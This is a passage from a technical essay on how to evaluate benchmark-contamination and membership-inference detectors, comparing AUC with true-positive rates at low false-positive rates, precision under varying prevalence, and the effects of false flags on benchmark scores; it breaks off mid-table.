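The objection to high FPRs applies to most audits. At an FPR of 50%, an auditor would discard half of the clean questions, which only makes sense if the goal is a small set that is almost certainly clean. The point about prevalence applies too, since an outside auditor usually doesn't know what share of the items leaked. For benchmarks, the case for a low FPR therefore depends mostly on how much harm a false accusation does, which varies from audit to audit, unlike the harm to an exposed patient.

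### Opposite rankings on image classifiers

Balanced accuracy is measured at a single threshold, so the comparison with Long and colleagues' attack doesn't directly test the AUC. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) also reported AUCs in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They trained 256 models for each setup and attacked each one, using the others as shadow models. One of their attacks applies the same threshold to every example and uses no shadow models. Another is offline LiRA, a version of LiRA that needs less compute and uses only shadow models that didn't train on the example. It flags the example if the target model is much more confident on it than those shadow models are.

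For CIFAR-10 with the original LiRA paper's training recipe, the global threshold had an AUC of 59.97% and offline LiRA had 55.58%. At 0.1% FPR, however, the global threshold detected 0.097% of the training images, about the same as random flagging, while offline LiRA detected 3.262%, more than 30 times as many. An attacker who chose by AUC would therefore have picked the global threshold, which can't reliably identify training images. The gaps in AUC and detection rate are both several times the standard deviation across the 256 models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

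Jebreel and colleagues repeated the comparison on other datasets, including GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. They also tried stronger measures against overfitting, such as more random changes to the training images, and transfer learning, which starts from a model that has already trained on a larger dataset:

| Dataset and training | Global threshold: AUC | Global threshold: TPR at 0.1% FPR | Offline LiRA: AUC | Offline LiRA: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
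|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original recipe | 59.97% | 0.097% | 55.58% | 3.262% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 56.19% | 0.110% | 49.31% | 0.539% |
| CIFAR-100, original recipe | 69.86% | 0.098% | 72.10% | 6.044% |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting and transfer learning | 58.47% | 0.158% | 52.56% | 0.294% |
| GTSRB, original recipe | 51.10% | 0.100% | 49.47% | 0.064% |

The two measures rank the attacks differently in three of these five cases. The most striking is CIFAR-10 with less overfitting, where offline LiRA's AUC is slightly below that of random guessing, but it catches five times as many training images as random flagging would. A variant that assumes the same spread for every image catches 1.479% of training images, about 15 times the random rate, with an AUC of 48.99%. On CIFAR-100 with the original recipe, offline LiRA does better on both measures, but the AUCs are similar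 even though it catches about 60 times as many training images as the other attack.

On GTSRB, both attacks perform close to chance, with no useful difference between them on either measure. The models in that row barely overfit, so any attack had little signal to detect. The size of the effect also depends on a favourable setup, because Jebreel and colleagues set the thresholds for these figures using the target model's own labelled scores, which an outside attacker wouldn't have.

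### Opposite rankings on language models

Image classifiers often train on the same pictures many times, while a large language model may see most of its training text only once. Evidence from language models is more relevant to benchmarks, but some of it is weaker than it looks.

Lau and colleagues compared detectors on 11 open models with known training data. Their own black-box detector, LCS, is named after its method for choosing which tokens to test, which looks for stretches of text that an item shares with the added context. They compared it with CoDeC, the grey-box method by Zawalski and colleagues that measures how added context changes the model's confidence, and with zlib, which divides a text's loss by its compressed size so that repetitive text doesn't look contaminated just because it is predictable.

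When the detectors scored whole datasets, CoDeC had a slightly higher AUC than LCS, 0.961 against 0.952. But at 5% FPR, LCS detected 89.3% of the datasets in the training data and CoDeC only 69.8%. Zlib had an AUC of 0.759 but a TPR of 14.7%.

The reported "TPR at 5% FPR" is the TPR with no false alarms, because each model was tested on so few unseen datasets. The totals in the paper imply that there were 17 for each of the nine models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public text collection, and 13 for each of the two trained on another collection, Dolma. A single false alarm would mean an FPR of 5.9% or 7.7%, respectively, which is over the limit. The unseen dataset with the highest score therefore determines the threshold, so one odd dataset could account for most of CoDeC's deficit.

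Lau and colleagues also ran a less fragile comparison. For each model, they chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the unseen datasets on the other ten models, which gave them more than 160 clean scores to work with. They also scored single documents, which is closer to flagging single benchmark items. The TPRs for whole datasets with one model's own threshold and for documents are at 5% FPR:

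| Detector | Datasets: AUC | Datasets: TPR, model's own threshold | Datasets: TPR, threshold from other models | Documents: AUC | Documents: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 69.8% | 85.3% | 0.856 | 35.0% |
| LCS | 0.952 | 89.3% | 89.9% | 0.780 | 17.3% |
| zlib | 0.759 | 14.7% | 20.2% | 0.771 | 27.9% |

With thresholds from other models, the gap between LCS and CoDeC shrinks from about 20 percentage points to less than 5. LCS correctly flagged 116 of 129 combinations of a model and a training dataset, and CoDeC flagged 110. Each wrongly flagged 9 of 179 combinations with an unseen dataset. The combinations also aren't independent, since the same few datasets recur across models, and six of the nine false positives from LCS were for one set of patents. The evidence that LCS is better than CoDeC at a low FPR is therefore weak. The evidence that zlib has a low TPR is much stronger,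 because it stays far behind with either kind of threshold.

When the items are documents rather than whole datasets, there are enough clean ones to measure detection at a low FPR. With up to 100 documents per dataset, a Pile model has about 1,700 unseen documents, so a 5% FPR allows about 85 false alarms. At that rate, zlib catches 27.9% of the training documents and LCS catches 17.3%, although their AUCs are nearly the same. LCS was far ahead on whole datasets, so an auditor can't assume that the better detector for one task is also better for the other.

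Another weakness of the zlib result is that most of the unseen datasets are newer than the training data or of a different kind, so a detector can partly separate seen from unseen datasets by style or subject. Lau and colleagues tested this with a classifier that used only the text and had no information about any model or its training data. It reached an AUC of 0.718 on whole datasets, but when no false positives were allowed, its TPR was zero. Requiring a low FPR exposed the problem here but wouldn't always, because a text classifier could also have a high TPR at a low FPR if the two groups were different enough.

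Random assignment removes this problem. Lau and colleagues further trained 14 models on randomly chosen parts of a pool of 16 datasets, producing 56 model versions. On single documents, zlib fell almost to chance, with an AUC of 0.555 and a TPR of 5.3% at 5% FPR, so its earlier lead over LCS probably came from differences between the texts. On whole datasets, CoDeC beat LCS on both measures, with an AUC of 0.951 against 0.858 and a TPR of 79.6% against 68.0%.

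Under random assignment, the two metrics rank one pair of detectors differently. On single documents, CoDeC had an AUC of 0.770 and a TPR of 17.0% at 5% FPR. SA-MIA, a detector that compares a text with continuations sampled from the model, had a lower AUC of 0.738 but a higher TPR of 21.8%. These figures are averages over 56 versions with hundreds of unseen documents each, so they are better evidence than the much larger gap between LCS and CoDeC on whole datasets. The difference is modest compared with those on CIFAR-10. The random assignment is also less realistic, since the models trained directly on a few small datasets, which probably makes contamination easier to detect than in ordinary pretraining.

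### When every detector is close to chance

The choice of measure matters less when no detector works well. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) built the MIMIR benchmark from the Pile's training and test sets. For each of seven sources, such as Wikipedia and research papers, it has 1,000 training texts and 1,000 unseen ones, so the two groups come from the same source and period. They tested five detectors on the Pythia models, which trained on the Pile and have up to 12 billion parameters.

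On every source except GitHub code, all detectors had an AUC below 0.6 and a TPR below 3% at 1% FPR. On Wikipedia with the largest model, the highest AUC was 0.579, from a detector that subtracts a second language model's loss from the loss of the model under test. Its TPR at 1% FPR was 0.6%, compared with 0.7% for the plain loss, a difference of one text in 1,000. Neither detector is useful for flagging single items by either measure.

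Here the AUC shows a weak signal that the TPR of 0.6% doesn't show. With 1,000 texts of each kind, an AUC of 0.579 is about six standard errors above 0.5. A signal this weak can't support an accusation about a single text, but it may add up over many texts, and someone who looked only at the TPR would have discarded the detector.

GitHub is the exception. On the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.656, and a detector that compares a text's loss with the losses of slightly altered copies had an AUC of 0.650. At 1% FPR, however, the plain loss caught 12.8% of the training texts, while the comparison with altered copies caught only 3.9%. Duan and colleagues suspect that GitHub looked easier because of how they filtered the data. Code is so repetitive that removing unseen files that overlapped too much with the training data left mostly unusual ones. The result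 may therefore be weak evidence about contamination, but it shows that detectors for language models can have similar AUCs and very different true-positive rates at a low FPR, once their scores separate the groups at all.

The poor results on the other sources might be due to weak detectors. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a much larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on parts of C4, a collection of web text. They chose the training texts at random from a common pool, so training texts and unseen ones did not differ in date or subject.

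LiRA clearly beat random guessing, but under typical training conditions its AUC was only between 0.547 and 0.699, depending on the model. Its most confident guesses were also unreliable. For a model with 140 million parameters, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores were training texts and 287 were not. Random picks from a pool with equal numbers of each would have included about 500 training texts. By either measure, the attack is too weak to support claims about individual texts, even though it requires far more computation than an outside auditor would have available for a large model.

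When Hayes and colleagues trained this model for ten passes over its training data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth, but the TPR at the lowest FPRs was lower after the later passes than after the earlier ones. They don't explain why. When they repeated another experiment with different orders of the training data and different target models, the TPR at a very low FPR varied considerably between runs, especially for larger models, so part of the drop might be noise. But a similar experiment with a 44-million-parameter model showed the same pattern. A second pass raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.744 and lowered the TPR at the lowest FPRs. If a model saw a benchmark several times, a higher AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that the most confident flags are more reliable.

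## What it costs to call clean items contaminated

A false flag does harm only when someone acts on it. The auditor may accuse the developer of training on the test, discount the model's score, or delete the flagged items and recompute the score from the rest. How often these actions are mistakes depends on the FPR and on how many items leaked.

### Accused developers and discounted results

Accusations of contamination publicly name companies. Computing's *Leading AI models accused of cheating benchmark tests* listed Alibaba, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, citing evidence that several leading models could reproduce popular test sets. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the dispute over Meta's Llama 4 models, in which critics alleged that Meta had deliberately trained on benchmark data, which Meta denied. An accused developer can't easily clear itself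 without giving others access to its training data.

Cheng and colleagues design a test that plants questions with a randomly chosen wrong answer in a benchmark and checks whether a model gives the planted answer. With ten answer options and a single planted pattern, a clean model that falls back on a favourite option when unsure would match by luck 10% of the time and be wrongly flagged as contaminated. They argue that an error rate that high would destroy any detector's credibility.

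Even a detector that wrongly flags few individual items can lead to false accusations against many developers if the accuser treats any flagged item as proof of a leak. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, all clean, and the detector's errors are independent. At 1% FPR, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. At 0.1% FPR, it is still 63%. To keep the chance of a false accusation at 1%, the accuser would need an FPR of about 0.001% per item.

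A false positive is more serious in a copyright lawsuit, where a rights holder must convince a judge that a model trained on a particular text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define the FPR in this setting as the chance that the rights holder would wrongly accuse the developer. They argue that nobody can establish it for a commercial model with ordinary membership inference, because that would require retraining the model many times without the disputed text and counting how often the test still came out positive. They accept some other kinds of evidence, such as long verbatim passages that the model reproduces.

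A result can also lose its value without any accusation. SWE-bench Verified was a standard metric in announcements of leading models for about 18 months before OpenAI stopped reporting it and recommended a different benchmark. The evidence of contamination was strong in that case, but a detector with many false positives could lead people to abandon a sound benchmark and ignore valid scores.

### From the false-positive rate to precision

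Someone who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are truly contaminated. It follows from the TPR, the FPR and the prevalence π. Among N items, πN are contaminated and the detector flags πN × TPR of them. The other (1 − π)N are clean and it flags (1 − π)N × FPR of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

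precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

In a benchmark of 1,000 items, 50 of which are contaminated (π = 5%), any detector at 1% FPR wrongly flags 9.5 of the 950 clean items on average. At that FPR, detector C correctly flags 41.2% of the contaminated items, or 20.6, so its precision is 20.6/30.1, or 68%. Detector A correctly flags only 6.4 items and B about 0.1, although all three detectors have an AUC of 0.80.

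| FPR | Wrong flags | Correct flags, detector C | Precision, C | Precision, A | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 13.7 | 93% | 60% | below 0.1% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 20.6 | 68% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 27.4 | 37% | 25% | 8% |
| 10% | 95 | 30.9 | 25% | 20% | 12% |

Raising C's FPR from 1% to 10% adds about 10 correct flags and 85 wrong ones. B's precision rises with the FPR, but only because its precision at the strictest thresholds is below the 5% that random flagging would achieve.

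The formula is easier to use as odds:

correct flags / wrong flags = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

At 5% prevalence there are 19 clean items for each contaminated one, so the TPR must be more than 19 times the FPR for most flags to be correct. Since the TPR can't exceed 100%, no detector can achieve this at an FPR above 5.3%. For 90% precision, the TPR must be 171 times the FPR, so even a detector that flags every contaminated item needs an FPR below 0.6%. Detector C reaches 90% precision at an FPR just under 0.2%.

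If few items leaked, only a strict threshold can make individual flags trustworthy, however good the detector is. This is a stronger argument for a low false-positive rate than the harm of a false accusation, because it applies to anyone who relies on individual flags.

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues made the same point about privacy attacks in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020). Researchers often measured an attack's "advantage", which is its TPR minus its FPR. The paper describes a theoretical case with 100 unseen records for every training record and an FPR of 1%. The advantage could be as high as 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, even though only about half of the records the attack flagged would be training records.

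### How widely prevalence varies

The prevalence of contamination varies widely between benchmarks. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text and searched it for 24 benchmarks. They cut each test item into overlapping 50-character pieces and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred somewhere in the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a public collection of web text for training language models, seven benchmarks had between 15.6% and 40.1% dirty items. The other 17 had 3.2% or less, and ten of those had none.

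If we treat the dirty share as the prevalence and assume that detectors A and C perform equally well on every benchmark, their precision at 1% FPR would be:

| Benchmark | Dirty items in DCLM-baseline | Precision, detector C | Precision, detector A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 40.1% | 97% | 90% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 27.7% | 94% | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 16.2% | 89% | 71% |
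| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 3.2% | 58% | 30% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.2% | 8% | 3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A flag from detector C is almost certainly right on SQuAD and almost certainly wrong on GSM8K, although nothing about the detector has changed.

Prevalence depends on the corpus as much as on the benchmark. In one web crawl from early 2025, 2.7% of SQuAD items were dirty, compared with 33.0% in another from the same months. For GSM8K, the figures were 5.5% and 0.8%. An auditor who doesn't know which crawls a developer used, or how the developer filtered them, could easily be wrong about the prevalence by a factor of ten.

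These shares are also only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. For SQuAD, for example, the search covered the reading passages but not the questions. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items found in DCLM-baseline. In 10.9% of them the question appeared without its answer, and 1% were false matches, so even an exact search of the training data has some false positives. One false match was the short question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also appeared in an unrelated dialogue.

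Because prevalence is uncertain, precision measured on one test set is a poor guide to precision on another. If a paper gives the TPR and FPR instead, readers can calculate precision for whatever prevalence they think plausible.

### The false alarms that early attacks left out

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that all the privacy papers they examined reported accuracy, precision and recall (another name for the TPR) but not the FPR. None of those three metrics shows how an attack treats unseen examples. Rezaei and Liu reran membership inference attacks on image classifiers and measured the FPR.

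On a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the attack had a precision of 87.3% and a TPR of 87.9%, but its FPR was 64.5%. The precision looked good because the test set had five training images for every unseen one, the same ratio as in CIFAR-100 itself. Calling every image a training image would have given a precision of 83.3% on the same set. When Rezaei and Liu changed only the mix of images, the TPR and FPR hardly moved, but the precision dropped to 57.7% with equal numbers of each and to 21.4% with five unseen images for every training image.

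Rezaei and Liu also gave the attacker far more help than a real one would have, including the correct labels for up to 80% of the data, and still found no attack with both high accuracy and a low FPR. That conclusion was too pessimistic as a general claim, since the Likelihood Ratio Attack of Carlini and colleagues later identified a substantial share of CIFAR-100 training images at 0.1% FPR. But Rezaei and Liu were right about the reporting. They also found that the attack's false alarms were far more common on images the ResNet classified correctly (83.7% FPR) than on images it misclassified (2.7%).

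### Lost items and a skewed benchmark

That pattern matters a lot to an auditor who deletes flagged items. If false flags fell on items at random, deleting them would do little damage. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the auditor wrongly deletes 100 questions at random. The expected score is still 60%. If we treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the standard error rises from 1.55 to 1.63 percentage points. Wrongly deleting items does more damage to a small benchmark such as the AIME, which has only 30 problems a year.

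Suppose that all 1,000 questions are clean, but the detector wrongly flags 100 on which the model does well, answering 90 correctly. The model answers 510 of the other 900 correctly, so removing the flagged questions lowers its score from 60% to 56.7%. To an auditor, this drop and the 90% score on the flagged questions look like contamination, though no question leaked. An honest competitor that scored 58% and had no questions flagged would now rank above the model.

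The size of the error follows from the share of items deleted, f, the accuracy on the deleted items, a_f, and the accuracy on the whole benchmark, a:

apparent inflation = f × (a_f − a) / (1 − f).

In this example, the false inflation is 0.1 × 0.3/0.9, or 3.3 points. If only 1% of the items were wrongly flagged, with the same accuracy on them, it would be 0.3 points. False flags lower the score most when they all fall on questions the model answered correctly, and even then a score of 60% would drop by only 0.4 points at 1% FPR, compared with 4.4 points at 10%.

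A significance test doesn't protect the auditor from mistaking easy questions for leaked ones. Deleting 100 questions at random would typically shift the score by about half a point, so a drop of 3.3 points is more than six standard deviations from what chance would produce. The test correctly rules out chance, but deleting easy questions would also lower the score.

The same subtraction is an established measure of contamination. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) call it the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the full benchmark minus its score on the part that a detector marks as clean. They compared several ways of matching test items against training data and assumed that methods and thresholds with a larger gain were better. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes choosing, for each benchmark, the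 threshold with the largest significant gain. Choosing by gain is reasonable if the flagged items leaked, but it also rewards a detector for flagging easy clean items. The hypothetical detector that wrongly flagged 100 questions would do well by this standard.

Matching against the actual training data reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A match is at least evidence that some of the text was there, but Singh and colleagues note that stock phrases such as "to make every square inch of the" can raise an item's contamination score. They proposed counting only the longest match partly for this reason. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had already reported false positives, which the researchers often found when they inspected benchmarks with many flagged items but almost no effect on the score. They also warned that the clean part might be easier or harder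 than the whole, which could hide real inflation.

Deleting contaminated items can skew a benchmark even when the detector is perfect. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulated this with two 8-billion-parameter models, only one of which had trained on test items. They drew tests of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and tried to recover the clean model's score. If the contaminated items were a random selection, deleting them worked. If they were mostly hard, deleting them made the test easier and the score too high. If they were mostly easy, leaving the score uncorrected was often better, because the model would have answered those items correctly anyway.

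Their alternative is to keep every item and adjust its result. The more likely an item is to be contaminated, the more weight the estimate gives to a prediction of how a clean model would have done on it. In the example with 100 false flags, a predictor that gave 90% accuracy on those questions would restore the score to 60%, even if the auditor was certain that all of them had leaked. If the predictor failed to account for how easy they were and gave 60%, the score would be 57%, hardly better than deletion. Good predictions are hard to get. On easy contaminated items from three benchmarks, the predictors that Wei and colleagues built from Llama 3.1, RoBERTa and Pythia were off by 2 to 24 percentage points on average.

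### Why false flags fall on predictable items

As with the loss threshold on images, an easy item outside the training data can score higher than a hard item in it. Suppose an ordinary question has an average log-probability of −1.5 under a clean model, an unusual question has −3.0, and training on either would add 0.5. A detector that flags scores above −1.8 would flag the ordinary question even though the model was never trained on it. It would miss the unusual question even after training, which raises the score only to −2.5.

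A strict threshold flags fewer clean items, but the ones it still flags are the most predictable clean items in the benchmark. In one of their attacks, Jayaraman and colleagues dealt with this by also excluding examples with an extremely low loss.

How closely predictable text is linked to correct answers depends on what the detector scores. In Rezaei and Liu's experiments the link was close to automatic, because the attack used the classifier's confidence in its own labels, and a classifier is usually more confident when it is right. A detector that scores a benchmark question together with its answer has a similar problem, because a model that assigns the correct answer a high probability will give the whole text a higher score. The link is weaker if the detector scores only the question, since a question can have ordinary wording and still be hard to answer. An auditor should therefore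 check the accuracy on flagged items instead of assuming that they are easy. Comparing that accuracy with the accuracy of models that are unlikely to have seen the items would help to separate leaked questions from easy ones.

### False positives in completion tests

Completion tests seem less exposed to this problem, because they require the model to write out the rest of an item. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often these tests flag problems that a model can't have seen. He tested seven open models from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Olmo 3 and R1-Distill (models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math). Each model received the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem's words and continued the text, always choosing the most probable next token.

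Anand scored the continuations in two ways. Exact match requires a continuation to reproduce the true ending word for word, ignoring small differences in formatting. The looser rule flags a problem if its continuation scores 0.75 or above on ROUGE-L, which measures similarity from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

On MATH-500, the flag rate depended heavily on how many words the model still had to produce. These are the rates for the larger model in each family, with 60% of the problem given and the ROUGE-L rule:

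| Words left to complete | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 31.5% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9 to 14 | 22.8% | 9.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| 15 to 24 | 16.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 5.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Depending on the model, between 49% and 73% of all flags came from endings of eight words or fewer. In MATH-500, 36% of problems have endings this short when the model is given 60% of the problem, and 73% do when it is given 80%.

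The table alone doesn't prove that the flags on short endings are false, since MATH-500 may well have leaked and a short ending is also easier to recall. Stronger evidence comes from 60 problems that Anand used as clean items, taken from the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests. For all seven models combined, exact match flagged none of them when the prompt contained 40% or 60% of the problem, while the ROUGE-L rule flagged 2.1% at 60%. At 80%, exact match flagged 8.6% and ROUGE-L flagged 13.1%. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which can be all that is left to complete at 80%.

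Three of the seven models were recent enough that they might have seen the 2025 problems. But all seven were released before the 2026 contest, and exact match at 80% still flagged 6.2% of the 2026 cases, with at least one false positive for every model. Similarly, Wu and colleagues had found false positives for Llama3.1-8B on the 2025 AIME.

An FPR of 8.6% is far too high for identifying single leaked items in a mostly clean benchmark. If 5% of the items were contaminated, even a test that caught all of them would have a precision of only 38% at that FPR. Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of a problem, preferring exact match, and requiring at least 15 remaining words.

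Stock phrases explain only part of the problem. Before the main experiment, Anand predicted that correcting for wording that different problems share would remove at least 30% of the flags on MATH-500, but it removed only 21%. He concludes that most flags on short endings arise because the beginning of a problem determines its ending, for example when the last words ask for a quantity the problem has already defined.

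Other models can serve as a control for this. If unrelated models also complete an ending, the ending is probably predictable. Anand therefore counted a flag as specific to a model only if that model's ROUGE-L score was at least 0.75 and the median score of models from other families was below 0.5. With 60% of the problem shown, this cut the flags for Qwen2.5-7B from 22.6% of MATH-500 to 11.4%, and those for Olmo-3-7B from 8.0% to 1.6%. The Qwen2.5-7B figure stayed between 9.8% and 12.0% for all three prompt lengths, while no model outside its family exceeded 3.4%. That is good evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised some of the benchmark. However, the control can miss real contamination. If several families trained on the same leaked problem, they could all complete it, and its ending would be mistaken for a predictable one.

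The completion test also seems to miss contamination. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could exactly complete more than half of MATH-500, yet the R1-Distill model built from it showed almost no specific recall. The later training may have removed the ability to recite the problems but not the benefit of having seen them. Anand says this result is consistent with a false negative but doesn't prove one. For Olmo 3, he searched two public text collections for passages from the problems, using its predecessor's training data as a stand-in for its own. The test flagged 1 of 28 problems that occurred in ordinary web text and 16 of 163 that occurred in neither collection. These numbers are too small to show a real difference, but they give no sign that the test was more likely to flag problems the model had seen.

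The small number of clean problems also limits how confident we can be in exact match's low FPR. For a single model, zero false positives on 60 problems is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 6%. Combining the seven models lowers that limit to 0.9%, but the calculation treats the 420 results as independent even though they come from the same 60 problems. The results show that exact match is much safer with a shorter prompt than with a longer one, but not yet that the shorter prompt keeps the FPR below 1%.

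## When missing a contaminated item costs more than a false alarm

Reporting the TPR at a low FPR makes sense when a false alarm does more harm than a miss, as it does when someone accuses a developer of training on a test. In some other uses of flags, a miss does more harm. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, then under Hand's loss formula the auditor should flag every item that is more than 10% likely to be contaminated. The threshold would be 90% if a false alarm were nine times as harmful as a miss.

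### Removing benchmark items from a training corpus

A developer who cleans a corpus before training has the best reason to accept false alarms. The detector is usually a text search that flags training documents containing benchmark items. A missed document can inflate the scores of every model trained on the corpus, while a wrongly removed one is a tiny part of the data. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains a benchmark item, and a search finds every such document at an FPR of 1%. About 99% of the removals would be wrong, but the developer would lose only 1% of the corpus.

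*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes such a search, which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence ran for a family of six open models. The team looked for runs of eight tokens that a training document shared with a benchmark question, and extended each match token by token. It then scored the overlap, giving rare runs more weight and requiring a closer match for short items. If the score was 0.85 or higher, the team removed the whole document. This removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets, but no more than 0.026% of the documents in any one dataset, so the loss would have been negligible even if every removal had been a mistake.

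Despite this, the team made its search stricter than the tool's default, requiring runs of eight matching tokens instead of five. About 87% of the matches it removed scored 0.95 or higher. The team also scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results, so scores on the others may still be inflated.

The team says its search can't find paraphrased or translated items. It is unclear how much these misses matter. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models on benchmark questions. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Yang, Chiang and colleagues in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded test items matched far larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues found instead that the gains vanished after rewording,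 but their models were much smaller and trained from scratch.

A looser search would catch more paraphrases. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured what this costs on 16 public collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, with 1.67 million items in total. Xin compared eight rules for removing items that match six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled a sample of possible matches without knowing which rules had flagged them. These are the results for four of the rules, with precision and the share of matches found measured on collections that Xin had set aside for the final test:

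| Removal rule | Items removed | Precision | Share of confirmed matches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or nearly exact text | 82 (0.005%) | 100% | 7% |
| The same, plus overlapping runs of words | 1,021 (0.06%) | 70% | 30% |
| The same, plus similarity in meaning of at least 0.80 | 16,067 (0.96%) | 16% | 99% |
| A language model judges unclear cases | 1,314 (0.08%) | 98% | 98% |

In a separate check of individual training items, 52 of the 59 that the loosest rule removed were different problems from the benchmark's. But the rule removed less than 1% of the data, which supports the view that wrong removals do little harm. Xin didn't train any models to measure their effect. Some wrongly removed problems differed from a benchmark item only in their numbers, and these may be unusually good practice material.

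The language-model judge avoids most of this trade-off, since it finds almost as many matches as the loosest rule and wrongly removes few items. The share of matches found is probably too high for every method, though, because it leaves out any match that none of the searches returned.

For this use, the natural measure is the FPR at a fixed high TPR, such as 95%. This is the share of clean documents the developer would lose to catch nearly all the contaminated ones.

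### Keeping only the clean items of a benchmark

An auditor who removes flagged items and recomputes a model's score also has reason to worry about misses, because every missed item stays in the score. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) derives the expected score after filtering. Let π be the prevalence, a₀ the model's accuracy on clean items and a₁ its accuracy on contaminated ones. The share of all items that are clean and survive the filter is c = (1 − π)(1 − FPR), and the share that are contaminated and survive is d = π(1 − TPR). The score on the remaining items is then

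(c × a₀ + d × a₁) / (c + d).

Suppose that 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items leaked, and that the model answers 50% of clean items and 90% of contaminated ones correctly. Its score without filtering is 62%, although it should be 50%. The three detectors with an AUC of 0.80 give these results:

| Detector and threshold | FPR | Items kept | Contaminated share of kept items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
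| A at 1% FPR | 1% | 955 | 27% | 61.0% |
| B at 1% FPR | 1% | 992 | 30% | 62.1% |
| C at 1% FPR | 1% | 869 | 20% | 58.1% |
| A at 95% TPR | 68% | 242 | 6% | 52.5% |
| B at 95% TPR | 45% | 398 | 4% | 51.5% |
| C at 95% TPR | 92% | 71 | 21% | 58.5% |

At 1% FPR, detector C is the best of the three, but it still leaves most of the inflation. At 95% TPR, B is the best and C is the worst, so someone who chose a detector for this job by its TPR at 1% FPR would choose the wrong one. To reach 95% TPR, C has to discard so many clean items that the few contaminated ones it misses make up a fifth of what remains.

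But the formula behind B's result assumes that the clean items B keeps are as hard as the ones it discards. False flags tend to fall on predictable items, which may also be easier. If the clean items that B discards were only 5 percentage points easier than the average clean item, the model's accuracy on the remaining clean items would fall by about 4 points, which is a larger error than the 1.5 points of inflation that B leaves. A high TPR therefore justifies the additional false positives only if the auditor can check that the discarded clean items aren't unusually easy.

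*When Benchmarks Leak* argues that filtering fails even with a good detector. On a model deliberately contaminated with MMLU questions, Min-K% missed about 14% of contaminated items at 10% FPR, and substantial inflation remained when much of the benchmark had leaked. With the accuracies in the example, the formula gives a filtered score of 52.5% if 30% of the items leaked and 65% if 80% did. The filter is useful in the first case, where it removes about four-fifths of the inflation, but it removes only about half in the second. Contamination from ordinary pretraining is much harder to detect, so a filter would usually remove less.

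### Controlling the false discovery rate

An auditor who publishes a list of flagged items may want to promise, for example, that no more than 10% of its labels are wrong. A low FPR can't guarantee this, because the share of wrong labels also depends on prevalence. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of earlier attacks that limited only the FPR, in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*. The auditor would need to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of wrong labels among the items a procedure selects.

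The first step is to turn each score into a p-value. To list contaminated items, the auditor needs a calibration set of n items that are known to be clean and otherwise resemble the candidates. The conformal p-value of a candidate is

p = (1 + number of calibration items that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If the candidate is clean, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that its p-value is 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

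The second step applies a rule that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The auditor sorts the m candidates from smallest p-value to largest and compares the p-value at rank r with the limit r × α/m, where α is the target FDR. The auditor then flags every candidate up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

Suppose there are 99 calibration items and 10 candidates, and the target is 10%:

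| Rank | Calibration items scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
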